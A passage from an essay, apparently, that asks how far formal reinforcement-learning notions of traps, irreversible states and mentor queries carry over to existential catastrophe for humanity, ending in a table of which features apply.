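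Randomness makes the boundary less sharp. If random events occasionally restored a few units, recovery would still be possible even at 15, so that state would no longer be a trap under the strict definition in *TW-CRL*. A designer would have to choose a cut-off instead, such as a 5% chance of recovery, and a different cut-off would move the boundary.

Greaves's definition based on chances can identify the loss without locating the boundary. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe has occurred if expected value fell by a large fraction between two dates, which can be far apart. If the expected value of the future fell by 5% a year, no single year would count as an existential catastrophe, but any period of 14 years would at a threshold of 50%, and any period of 45 years would at 90%. Historians can therefore use the definition to establish that a catastrophe happened in a given period.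 A decision-maker needs to know how much time is left, which requires an estimate of where the boundary is, even one with a wide margin of error.

### What carries over

The ratings below are judgments based on the arguments above, and none of the researchers has tested them.

| Feature of the formal work | Does it carry over? | Reason or added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One history without a reset | Yes | Nobody outside humanity can restore it |
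| Chances of survival multiply | Yes | A constant risk per century still adds up |
| A trap as a permanent loss of value | With added assumptions | People must agree on what is valuable, including the value of a world without people, and use a long enough horizon |
| A point-of-no-return set | With added assumptions | It needs a model of society, a measure of what is being lost, and a forecast of how far people will cooperate |
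| Asking a mentor | With added assumptions | Someone must be competent in unprecedented situations and safe from manipulation |
| Learning from labelled catastrophes | Not for extinction | Near misses and smaller incidents can only partly replace the missing examples |
| One agent that carries out the best policy | No | A way back may exist that no single actor can take |
| A limit on average cost over many episodes | No | Humanity has one episode, though a limit on its lifetime risk would still make sense |
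| A return to exactly the same state | No | History never repeats a state exactly, and many permanent changes are welcome |
| Discounting with a short horizon | No | It gives almost no weight to a distant permanent loss |
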